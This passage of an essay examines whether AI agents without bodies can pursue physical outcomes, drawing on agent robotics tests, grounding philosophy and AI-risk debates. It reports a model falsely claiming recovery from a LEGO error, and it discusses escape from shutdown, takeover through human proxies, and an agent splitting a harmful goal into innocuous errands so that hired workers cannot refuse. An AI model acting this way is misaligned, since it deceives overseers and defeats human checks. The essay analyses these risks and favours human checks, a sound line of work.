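| Build a given LEGO structure | Stable builds, properly connected, with each brick within 3 mm | 0–50% |

GPT-6 Astra completed half of the LEGO structures with one harness and only 10% with another. Each pairing of model and harness attempted only 10 to 30 cases of each task, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large suggests that an agent's competence depends partly on the software around it.

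Many of the LEGO failures occurred because bricks were a few millimetres out of place and overlapped without locking together. Adding camera views didn't solve this, because the models still failed to detect the misalignment. They also didn't look more often when an object was harder to see. In the smart home, models often scheduled an action but didn't get the room or device into the required state by the deadline. The most successful combination met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks.

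Models failed in 7 of 15 cases when they used two robot arms together. GPT-6 Astra's arms got in each other's way, while Claude Opus 5 often failed to steady a piece with one arm as the other worked on it. Models also missed changes they hadn't commanded. GPT-6 Astra treated a drift of about 21 mm in a pair of bricks as minor settling and carried on with the old coordinates. Claude Opus 5 reported that it had recovered from a mistake when the supporting bricks were still about 7 cm out of place.

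These results suggest a problem that better sensors may not fix. The gauge at Texas City couldn't show the true level, but here the agent could ask for more pictures and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why the loop breaks in real laboratories

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratories in which software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. The reviewers conclude that these systems fail more often because the loop between choice and result becomes unreliable than because the software chooses slightly inferior experiments. This is their judgement, not a count of failures, but they give specific reasons.

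The most common problem in their account is an experiment that the equipment can't carry out. A mixture may separate, clog the dispenser or turn into a gel too early. A list of permitted volumes won't exclude such a mixture, because each ingredient can be within its limit. A system can also be overconfident and keep choosing experiments that look promising in its own model, although noise or some unmeasured factor makes them fail. Conditions also change as instruments drift, reagents age and the room gets warmer. Finally, language models can write plausible plans that aren't executable procedures, which is why Ginkgo's software checked GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them.

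Soft materials such as gels and polymers make this harder, because the order and timing of the steps can matter as much as the ingredients. Two batches with the same recipe may come out differently if one stood for an hour before curing. An agent whose records contain only recipes would see the difference as random variation. To explain it, the agent would also need the waiting time, and someone would have to suspect that waiting matters before recording it.

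The reviewers recommend recording failures along with their causes. An agent that reads that the dispenser clogged learns something about which mixtures to avoid, but it can learn almost nothing from a missing result.

### Extending the interface

An agent can deal with many of these gaps by asking people to add to the interface or by using what is already there in a new way.

Combining existing readings is usually the easiest option. At Texas City, liquid started flowing into the tower again at 9:51 a.m., but the heavy liquid that should have been leaving didn't start flowing out until 12:59 p.m. An agent that subtracted the outflow from the inflow would have had good reason to doubt a falling level reading, though it would have had to trust the flow meters and know how much liquid the tower held at the start. After the accident, investigators used this kind of calculation to establish that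 the night shift had already filled the tower to 13 feet, when the gauge reading corresponded to only about 9.

Cooks check whether jam will set by putting a drop on a cold plate and pushing it with a finger to see if it wrinkles. The agent could ask a worker to do this and send a photograph, which would take a few minutes and let the agent judge the jam's texture by its appearance. The agent would have to trust the worker to use the right batch and a cold plate, and the photograph wouldn't show whether the jam smelled burnt.

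For smell, the agent could test applicants and hire one who passes. A common test is to give a person three samples, two of them identical, and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 3 chance each time, and a 1 in 243 chance of getting five right in a row. But if 29 people apply, the median for a listing on RentAHuman, and all of them guess, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will get five in a row. The test also depends on whoever prepares the samples, and it shows only that a person can detect a difference, so somebody still has to decide how much burning customers will accept.

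A trial batch uses some fruit and takes about an hour, and it tests the whole process at once. The agent then has to assume that the full batch will behave the same way, which is risky because a small pan heats differently from a large kettle. GPT-5's cheapest protein recipe, for instance, made far more protein in hand-prepared tubes than in the robots' plates. If a trial fails, it helps to know how often experts fail. Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took them and how many it usually takes now, so that others can tell when to keep trying.

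A new sensor costs more but can run all day. One kind presses a probe into the jam and records the force. To make that number useful, people have to taste jams of different firmness and say which are right. An agent could commission this work and so create a new link between the force reading and texture, but it would be relying on the tasters' judgement and on next year's fruit behaving like this year's.

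People can add new commands too. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where some instruments had no software interface for an agent to call. The researchers had one program operate these instruments through their ordinary screens, and trained a two-armed robot to handle the electrodes and other apparatus. The system then searched for the best way to remove a dye from water. Over 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, mostly in the last round. The researchers point out that the loss of colour doesn't prove that the dye had broken down completely. An agent whose goal was clean water would need another measurement, such as the organic carbon left in it.

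All these additions start with somebody noticing a gap. The people whose TEA lasers failed could have measured the lead at any time, but they didn't know that its length mattered. An agent in their position could pay for detailed photographs of a working laser and the failed copy, list the differences, and swap parts to find the one responsible. If only one of twenty differences mattered, swapping half of the remaining candidates each time would find it in at most five tests. This wouldn't have helped one British group that Collins heard about, who could see no differences between their laser and a working one and gave up.

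## Whether the agent needs a body of its own

An agent that pays for photographs and force sensors can detect more than it could before, but it relies on other people's eyes and equipment. According to Premise 3 of the borrowed grounding argument, this is enough, because steering a physical outcome requires ties to the outcome and feedback about it, but not bodily contact of the agent's own.

People who think an agent needs a body of its own have different reasons. It might need one to mean anything by its words, to learn enough about the world to make a plan, to carry the plan out, or to check the result. An agent may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, a retired plumber with bad knees can plan a repair and check it but can't crawl under the sink to do it.

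### Harnad's demand for a robot

Harnad thinks a speaker needs a body to mean anything. In his post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says that the word "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and handle apples. Harnad concludes from a study of the structure of dictionaries that someone who had about 1,000 grounded words could learn all the others from definitions alone. But the learner has to get those 1,000 words from something other than definitions, because otherwise each definition would only lead to more words they don't understand.

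A language model trained only on text has no such words, so Harnad holds that its sentences mean something only to its users. He allows that a model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it". In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he says the robot would have to be indistinguishable from a person in both what it does and what it says, with no time limit. He calls anything less, such as a chess program, a fragment.

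An agent with tools is a fragment by this standard, but it can pick out an apple in a photograph and have a robot arm move it, so it has some capacity to recognise and handle apples. The camera and the arm belong to somebody else, but if capacity is what matters, it's hard to see why ownership should. A robot's own camera also sends its pictures along a cable to a computer, and a longer cable doesn't obviously make a grounded word ungrounded. Harnad's better objection would be that the agent can do this with only a few kinds of thing, and only while the connection lasts.

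Floridi, Jia and Tohmé are more pessimistic. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* compares two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can draw on both texts and direct experience of the world, whereas a language model has only the texts. The texts are meaningful because the people who wrote them have seen snow, grasped cups and answered to others for what they said. The paper uses the phrase "inheritance is not possession" to mean that the model benefits from this experience and accountability without having either itself.

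The paper uses the texts to define when a model's answer is sound: a well-informed person could draw every claim in it from reliable content. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound even though it leaves out water, but adding soil would make the answer unsound. A model that has only text can't look at a plant to find out which answer is right.

An agent with tools can do something like looking. Floridi and his co-authors anticipate this and reply that the outputs of tools are "still content", so tools only add to what the model consults. This seems wrong for instruments. They define content as text that humans have written, but when a thermometer in a vessel reads 52 °C, nobody wrote the 52. Engineers chose the scale, and the vessel's temperature determined the number. They also list reliable channels of information from the world as one aspect of grounding,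 and a working thermometer is such a channel.

Floridi and colleagues could answer that a reading only represents the vessel, which is different from experiencing its heat. But they think current robots have the same basic defect as chatbots, since robots' sensors also produce data without the kind of experience that people have, so a body wouldn't help. Only Harnad's argument gives a reason to want the agent to have a body, because he thinks a good enough robot might mean what it says.

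### Is dependence on other people a defect?

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that people often refer to things through long chains of testimony, and that a language model is one more link in such a chain. They accept that a text-trained model differs substantially from a person, because it relies on others completely and not just for some words.

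Harnad's point about dictionaries shows that somebody must have had contact with the world, but not that every speaker must, so it doesn't make that difference decisive. If nobody had ever seen, touched or tasted anything, no collection of definitions would be about apples. But a speaker can use words that get their meaning from other people's contact with the world, just as a shopkeeper can spend coins without owning a mint.

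Harnad would say that a listener can't understand what she hears unless enough of her own words are already grounded. That may well be true of understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière leave aside. But language users normally depend on other people for what their words refer to. The model is an extreme case of this, and an agent that can read a thermometer is a slightly less extreme one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a two-part test for whether a system's internal state refers to something. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through many intermediaries, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because that information was useful. For example, some brain cells respond to edges in what a person sees, and evolution preserved them because they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that chatbots can pass the test too, because developers train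 them to give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

A body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a 2022 project in which a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps and other software moved a robot to carry them out. Nobody trained the model on whether the robot brought the apple, so the robot's movements did nothing to connect the model's word "apple" with apples. Training on pictures isn't enough either. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, connects the word with images of apples, but Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in its training that gave it the function of being right about apples themselves.

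In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links images and movements to success at a task. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help bring about a particular result. The same reasoning should apply to an agent without a body if its developers train it on whether its tool calls warmed the right tube. That training would favour states that help warm the right tube, regardless of who owned the heater.

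One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers to succeed, and asked what the difference was. There may be no sharp difference, and a temperature controller may represent temperature in a very limited way. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but says the problem remains unsolved.

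### Norms of use

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that this debate rests on a mistaken picture of language, in which words get their meaning by attaching to objects. Gubelmann instead holds that meaning comes from a community's norms for using its sentences. "This is a dog" has a meaning because English speakers have norms about when to say it, while nobody has norms for "tkr br drkg", so it is meaningless. A language model can learn these norms from the patterns they leave in text.

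Gubelmann argues mainly against a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in one islander's place. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus will fail because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

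Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them long enough, it could give good advice without ever seeing a stick.

The octopus would still need replies from the islander to steer the fight. If the stick broke, the octopus could suggest something else only if the islander had time to report it. The octopus could get this feedback by telegraph.

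Harnad answers in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* that a speaker can understand words and mean what they say only if, for at least a basic set of words, they can detect and interact with the things those words name. Skill with names and descriptions isn't enough. Floridi and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that people use language models within practices that have norms, but the models don't take part in those practices because nobody can hold a model responsible for its output.

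Gubelmann's view fits laboratory labels fairly well, since the staff's norms determine how to use the label "sample 14". The point about responsibility also has some force, because if the agent ruined a sample, the staff would blame the company that supplied the agent. But a robot arm wouldn't make the agent any more accountable, so this objection doesn't support requiring a body either.

One part of Gubelmann's case is out of date. Gubelmann denies that we need to attribute inner symbols to language models, partly because models in 2024 were poor at systematic reasoning. Models are now much better at it, and Gubelmann acknowledged that the argument would have to be reconsidered if a need to attribute inner symbols arose.

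### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether any possible being could think without ever having been able to sense. The philosopher Avicenna came close to describing one in the eleventh century. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. The man would still be aware he existed. Chalmers points out that this man has senses but isn't using them.

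Chalmers's example is an AI system without senses or mental images that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system. Chalmers argues that it is therefore possible, unless someone can show that something about thinking rules it out.

Chalmers thinks the concept of red may well depend partly on seeing, but he sees much less reason to believe that the concept of two does. Some thinking may involve the body or physical action, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that all thinking does. He thinks a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about, and he doesn't argue that language models think.

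Arithmetic is an easier case because it is the same in every laboratory, whereas an agent heating samples has to deal with a particular tube. Chalmers finds it plausible that some concepts, such as the concept of water, require a relation to one's surroundings. Thinking about a particular tube surely requires a relation to that tube, which the agent's tools can supply. Chalmers also defines sensing broadly, so that input from the outside world counts even without conscious experience. By that definition, an agent reading a thermometer is sensing, even though the sensor isn't its own.

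### Learning about the world without perceiving it

Even if an agent's words refer to things, it might know too little about those things to plan. But people blind from birth can learn a lot about colour without ever seeing it. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) report that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. Yet both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also drew similar conclusions about unfamiliar objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

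An earlier study from the group, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two sighted groups. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about the size, shape and texture of animals, and disagreed most about colour. This counts against the idea that blind people simply remember what sighted people tell them, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seem to have worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives.

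An agent may have a similar mixture of knowledge. It could know that light spoils a certain reagent and infer that the laboratory probably keeps it in a dark bottle, but be wrong about the colour of the cap, which it can ask about if the colour matters.

Harnad has a good reply to the comparison, which is that blind people use what they learn by touching, hearing and moving to make sense of what sighted people tell them. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023), he says the same of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months but could still feel things and sense her own movements. The colour studies show that people can make up for one missing sense, which doesn't establish that a learner could make up for all of them.

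Studies of language models suggest where the gaps are. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from models. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is, less close on sensory features, and least close on how much a word involves moving parts of the body. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

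These were earlier models, and rating words is very different from planning an experiment. But the pattern fits the idea that text conveys some kinds of knowledge better than others. When holding a tube at 60 °C, it helps to know that an enzyme stops working above a certain temperature, a fact stated plainly in textbooks. Freeing a jammed stopper depends on knowing how hard to twist, which is close to the models' weakest area.

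An agent may not need much bodily experience to plan. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents could handle simulated robot tasks that mainly require deciding what to do and in what order, without first being shown the movements. An agent can also learn from the results of its own commands, as GPT-5 did when it designed new protein recipes after reading the yields of earlier ones. So an agent without a body can learn enough for many plans, and is most likely to fail when a plan depends on grip, force or touch.

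### Carrying out the plan

The embodiment objection is right that something physical has to warm the tube, but a heating block or a technician with a water bath can do that. For this task, the agent needs access to something or someone that can do it.

An agent's access to the physical world can be too slow. A tube that rolls off a bench one metre high hits the floor in less than half a second. An agent that needs several seconds to interpret a picture can't catch it, and an arm of its own wouldn't help unless something faster controlled it. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree, and pull a hand away from a hot pan by reflex before they think.

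Most agents lack a body because developers have chosen to use them without one, and this could change quickly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A real kitchen would probably be harder, but claims about what agents can never do shouldn't depend on their current lack of a body.

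How well a model uses a robot depends heavily on the software between them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a study called CaP-X, in which twelve leading models wrote programs to control robots. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without ready-made commands designed by people. Giving the models more computation as they worked helped close the gap.

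For these models, a robot is another interface. The model specifies where the hand should go, and software that other people wrote or trained calculates how to move the joints, much as a plant's controller sets how far a steam valve opens. A robot body would let an agent do more things, but the agent would still borrow most of the skill from software like this.

Robots also borrow grounding from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Such robots learn from people who operate them remotely, often hundreds of times for one task. Tasks that seem to need touch may therefore need less of it than their designers think, at least once people have provided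 enough examples.

### Checking the result

To check a result, an agent needs a signal that would have been different if the plan had failed. The sensor doesn't have to belong to the agent. A thermometer in the tube provides this signal for sample 14 even if the agent has never been in the building. The operators at Three Mile Island were in the control room but lacked such a signal, so they couldn't tell that a valve was open.

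A body would still be useful because it would let the agent notice things that nobody thought to ask about. A technician reading a thermometer may smell a solvent leak, but an agent that receives only the readings it requests will miss the leak unless somebody tells it.

People's senses also rarely all fail together. If a loose wire makes a display show 20 °C, the vessel still feels hot and may still be steaming. An agent whose readings all come through one program can lose them all at once. Its owners could reduce the risk by installing cameras, microphones and gas detectors that work independently of the control system. These would provide much of what a body does, but not the ability to walk over and look behind the tank.

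A robot could do that, and the agent would no longer have to trust a worker's report. But it would have to trust whoever maintains the robot and its cameras. It would also have to interpret what the cameras showed, which models often failed to do in the LEGO tests by Dai and colleagues.

Checking in general therefore doesn't require a body, and having one doesn't guarantee good checks. A body helps mainly with failures that nobody foresaw.

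### Whether the agent and its helpers form one system

Another way to defend an agent that seems to lack a body is to argue that it has one. On this view, the agent is part of a larger system that includes the heater, the thermometer and the technician, and that system can touch tubes.

The idea draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. They note that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether this last feature is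 essential.

An agent's helpers have these features to different degrees:

| Feature | The agent's saved notes | A thermometer it can read | A hired technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always there | Yes, if the software keeps them | While the connection works | During her shift |
| Easy to consult | Yes | Yes | She may be busy |
| Trusted automatically | Often, though they may be out of date | Often, though it may have drifted | Only if the agent never checks her reports |
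| Accepted earlier | Yes | No, each reading is new | Only for facts the agent gave her |

The notes fit best because they work much like Otto's notebook. The thermometer is more like an eye than a memory, so the last feature may not matter for it.

Automatic trust is useful but risky. Otto could not get around easily if he checked every address in his notebook. But the agent whose vessel sat at 45 °C while the screen showed 60 °C had trusted its thermometer too readily. The more an agent treats a sensor as part of itself, the less likely it is to notice when the sensor is wrong. People have the same problem with their own eyes, but they have had more time to learn when their eyes can mislead them.

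Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can sometimes serve the same role as the notebook, and suggest that someone's accountant or secretary might hold some of that person's beliefs. It is easier to accept that another person can store an agent's information than that another person's work is the agent's own action. Hired people have their own aims, so the worker in San Francisco who kept arriving late despite Luna's warnings was not a malfunctioning part of Luna's body.

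Treating workers as parts of the agent also misattributes their actions. Suppose the agent mistakenly orders a warm bath for blood samples, and a technician puts them in the fridge instead. The technician has corrected the agent's mistake, but if she were part of the agent's body or mind, we would have to say that the agent had corrected itself.

The larger claim would not establish premise 3 in any case. Chalmers notes that the usual arguments for extended minds show at most that some thinking extends into tools, and that the argument he made with Clark assumes that some thinking doesn't. Treating everything involved as one larger system doesn't show whether the agent's own choices steer the outcome.

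The people, software and laboratories that an agent acts through are more like a delivery company's staff than like a body. The company moves parcels only through its workers, who can be late, correct a bad instruction or resign. If all its drivers left, it couldn't move a parcel. Despite this dependence, it can aim to get a parcel to Leeds by noon, send a second van when the first breaks down, and find out from the customer whether the parcel arrived.

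## The claim that an AI without a body cannot be dangerous

A delivery company can cause a road accident even though it acts only through its drivers. Yet some people say that an AI program can't seriously hurt anyone because it can't touch anything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they try to answer, among other doubts, the objection that an AI is "just a disembodied intelligence trapped in a computer".

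People seldom spell this doubt out, but it can be written as an argument:

1. An AI can cause serious physical harm only by competently pursuing physical outcomes.
2. Competently pursuing physical outcomes requires grounded understanding.
3. A system without a body has no grounded understanding.

So an AI without a body cannot cause serious physical harm.

"Grounded understanding" could mean two things. If it means only that something connects the system's symbols to the world, borrowed grounding contradicts premise 3. GPT-5 had no eyes or hands in Boston, but its files named real reagents and the yields it received were measured in real wells. If it means understanding in Harnad's fuller sense, premise 3 may well be true, but then premise 2 is false, because GPT-5's recipes made protein whether or not the model understood what protein is.

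Borrowed grounding doesn't affect premise 1, but the premise is doubtful because an agent can cause harm without intending to. Nobody at Texas City meant to cause an explosion. Similarly, an agent that relies on a transmitter with the wrong range could scald someone while trying to hold a vessel at 60 °C, and a less competent agent would make such mistakes more often. Premise 1 is more plausible if it covers only deliberate, large-scale harm, since a plan with hundreds of steps rarely succeeds by accident.

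Rejecting the argument doesn't show that agents are dangerous. It leaves open whether an agent would attempt something harmful, whether it would be good enough to succeed, and whether people would let it.

### The reply that an AI can act through others

Writers on AI risk have long answered that a capable system doesn't need a body because it can get people to act for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a system much more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book's online supplement that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation".

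This reply combines two claims. The first is that an AI can bring about physical results through people and services, which the café, the shop and the cloud laboratory all support. The second is that an AI could do this well enough to cause a catastrophe while people tried to stop it, which the same examples support much less. Mona got bread delivered but also ordered eggs that nobody could cook, and Luna could not get one worker to arrive on time. But these failures don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who are writing about far more capable systems.

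*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems at about human level could be enough to defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. Large numbers are easy to imagine because copying software takes little effort. But a thousand copies of Mona would still need resources, including a thousand kitchens and people to work in them.

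Some people accept that an AI could affect the physical world but doubt that it would want to. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure, and that material resources are useful for most goals. They note that humans have no instinctive interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but dig enormous mines because they want metal. An AI with ambitious goals may therefore have a reason to affect the physical world, though this doesn't show that it would succeed.

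### Whether a machine can aim at anything

The essay *Physical intelligence* lists features that come with having a body, including caring how things turn out and pursuing goals. A sceptic could conclude that a system without a body doesn't care about any outcome and so pursues none.

An agent can bring a tube to 60 °C as long as its commands depend on its goal and on the reports it gets. Indifference to being hurt could also make a system less safe. A worker who smells gas leaves the building and warns others, partly because she doesn't want to be hurt, but an agent directing the same job from another city doesn't have that reason to stop.

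Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can engineer a machine that surpasses human intelligence, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). They say engineers can build a device to meet a requirement only if they can model how it will behave. In their view, organisms and human brains can't be modelled well enough, because these systems keep changing, respond to their context, and can turn tiny differences into large ones. They also argue that seeking power requires a will, which they think no computer can have.

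Part of this argument applies to an agent's surroundings as well as its design. Workplaces and cities contain many systems that nobody can predict in detail. A plan that depends on exactly what a hundred people will do over the next year will probably fail, however clever the planner is.

But an agent that gets feedback doesn't have to predict everything. The agent that tuned ion sources in China usually got a beam, even though identical settings could produce very different currents.

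Landgrebe and Smith also take a demanding definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. By his definition, an intelligent creature deals appropriately with a new kind of situation suddenly, without trial and error. GPT-5 reached its cheapest recipe after the laboratory had tested tens of thousands of others, so the process wasn't intelligent by this definition, but it still produced the protein. If trial and error can also lead to a harmful outcome, a system could cause one without being intelligent in Scheler's sense.

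Their point about the will is most relevant to predictions that an AI will seize power for its own purposes. It offers less reassurance about an agent that carries out a person's harmful instruction, or that pursues a harmless one by harmful means. *Machine Intentions* discusses a similar argument, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, and treats it as open to challenge. Even people who make this argument accept that a machine's behaviour can surprise its designer, so an agent with only derived aims could still do something that no person intended.

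### Slow, costly and stoppable

Other sceptics accept that AI can affect the world but expect the world to slow it down. This differs from claiming that an agent can't aim at physical outcomes at all, which would mean nobody had to guard against it. If agents can pursue physical outcomes, but only slowly and with difficulty, people are safe as long as somebody uses the delay to check what the agents are doing. Having time to notice a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though its navigators had months of warning signs.

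The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of this view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between an increase in AI capabilities and its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, which gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

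The need to learn from practical experience is one of these limits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that AI can't get much further by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which depends on people adopting it. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. According to a summary of this point in Jotwell, an online law journal, buying more chips won't speed up this kind of learning. The protein experiments are a small example, because each plate normally spent 20 hours in an incubator however quickly GPT-5 could design the next one.

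In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that experiments take time. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour in the store, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

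They argue that a better thinker can also shorten the time spent on experiments. It might find the answer in existing data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. They also mention the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years by improved methods. Both sides can use this example, because the methods improved enormously but the project still took about 13 years.

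How far a much better thinker could speed up physical work is therefore uncertain, and nobody has tested a system like the ones Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They draw the fairly modest conclusion that the need for experiments is a weaker constraint than it seems.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs rests on how slowly organisations adopt technology. A hospital, for example, may spend years approving an agent. Their argument about deliberate misuse can't rest on this, because an attacker could start using the same agent immediately, without waiting for an organisation to change its workflows.

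Kapoor and Narayanan rely on other obstacles to misuse. A biological attack, for example, also requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. They want governments to strengthen the checks at these points by screening orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which also works against attackers who don't use AI. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful AI, which they consider brittle because it depends on a single barrier. But they admit that the US government has so far done little of this, so some of the safeguards they describe are still proposals.

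### Where people can refuse

An agent that borrows its connection to the world depends on the people who provide it, and any of them can stop the agent. A technician can refuse an order, a supplier can close an account, and a control engineer can remove a valve from the list of signals the agent may change.

How well people, software and lab equipment can stop a harmful request from an AI agent depends on the information available to them. A heating block will heat to 60 °C whatever the purpose, and software that enforces limits has no information about why the agent chose a setting within them. A technician who knows that a tube contains blood can question an order to warm it, but she has no reason to if the label says only "sample 14".

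*Liberty by Design* makes a related argument about human rulers. A commander who wants to seize power needs soldiers, and most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Companies and governments also need workers, who can leave. An automated army or company would lack this check, because its machines would do what its leaders ordered.

The same would be true of an agent that gave orders to machines. Agents have already moved motors at an X-ray station and set voltages on an ion source through software, so Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson overstate the difference when they write that digital AI acts on the physical world only through human hands, while robots will act on it directly. People still load and repair the machines, as they did at Ginkgo. But someone who refills a robot's reagent bottles sees much less of an experiment than someone who carries it out, so automation can remove a check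 even when people still work in the lab.

The developer or the user can also switch the agent off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. If it did, its developer could no longer stop it. But they also say that the digital realm depends on physical infrastructure, so the escaped system would still need computers and electricity that people maintain, at least until it could replace them. Those people could cut it off if they knew it was there.

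### Splitting a job among people who see only their part

An order can also look harmless because it is one small part of a larger plan. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary in the legal publication JURIST, warns that an agent could divide one goal into many ordinary errands and give each to a different stranger through a site such as RentAHuman. Only the agent, and perhaps the person who gave it the goal, would know what the errands were for.

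Suppose that a harmful job needs ten workers, and that each would have an even chance of refusing if they knew its purpose. The chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 1,024. If each worker instead sees only one errand and has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 90%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the workers decide independently. The number of workers is the same in both cases, so in this example nearly all of the protection comes from their knowing what the job is for.

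A worker's refusal may also achieve little if the worker doesn't tell anyone, because someone else can take the errand. Refusing does more good when the worker reports the errand to somebody who can compare it with the agent's other orders.

If an agent hides the purpose of a job, the workers can't correct the agent's mistakes, as the baristas in Stockholm did, or suggest an easier way to do the job. Dividing a complicated job that depends on skilled judgement among workers who don't know its purpose therefore makes it more likely to fail. This protects people less against simple jobs, which workers can do without an explanation.

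People have always been able to divide work this way. JURIST argues that an AI agent differs in scale, since it could write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write one email. The site can also release each payment automatically, without anyone on its staff seeing enough to know what the tasks accomplish together.

Someone other than the workers would then have to review all the orders together. A marketplace can compare all the tasks one account posts, and a laboratory can compare all the experiments one customer requests. The company running the agent is often best placed to do this, because the agent's log may contain the original goal along with every order. But this doesn't help if the company or the user wants the harmful result.

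### Who answers for an unwitting worker's act

If these checks fail and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this question mainly under UK criminal law. Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty mind, which usually means the person intended the crime or knew the relevant facts. When an AI agent hires someone, the worker may perform the act without a guilty mind.

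The law already covers people who use others in this way. It calls a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for somebody else an "innocent agent" ("agent" here means the human). Krook's example is the old English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing about the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the murder, as though he had given the child the apple himself.

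A hired worker who knows nothing about a crime would normally have the same protection as the wife. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), the court held that a person must know at least the essential matters that constitute an offence to be guilty of helping with it. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may not be protected, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty mind. A worker who knows about the crime can be guilty even though nobody can prosecute the AI that gave the order.

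The doctrine works in the poisoned apple case because a guilty person was behind the innocent one. The hired worker may have only an AI agent behind them, which isn't a legal person and isn't regarded by the law as having a mind. If a user told the agent to commit the crime, the user is responsible. But if the user asked for something lawful and the agent chose a criminal way to do it, there may be no one in the chain with a guilty mind.

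Krook works through five situations:

| Situation | Is the user liable? | Is the developer? | Is the hired worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
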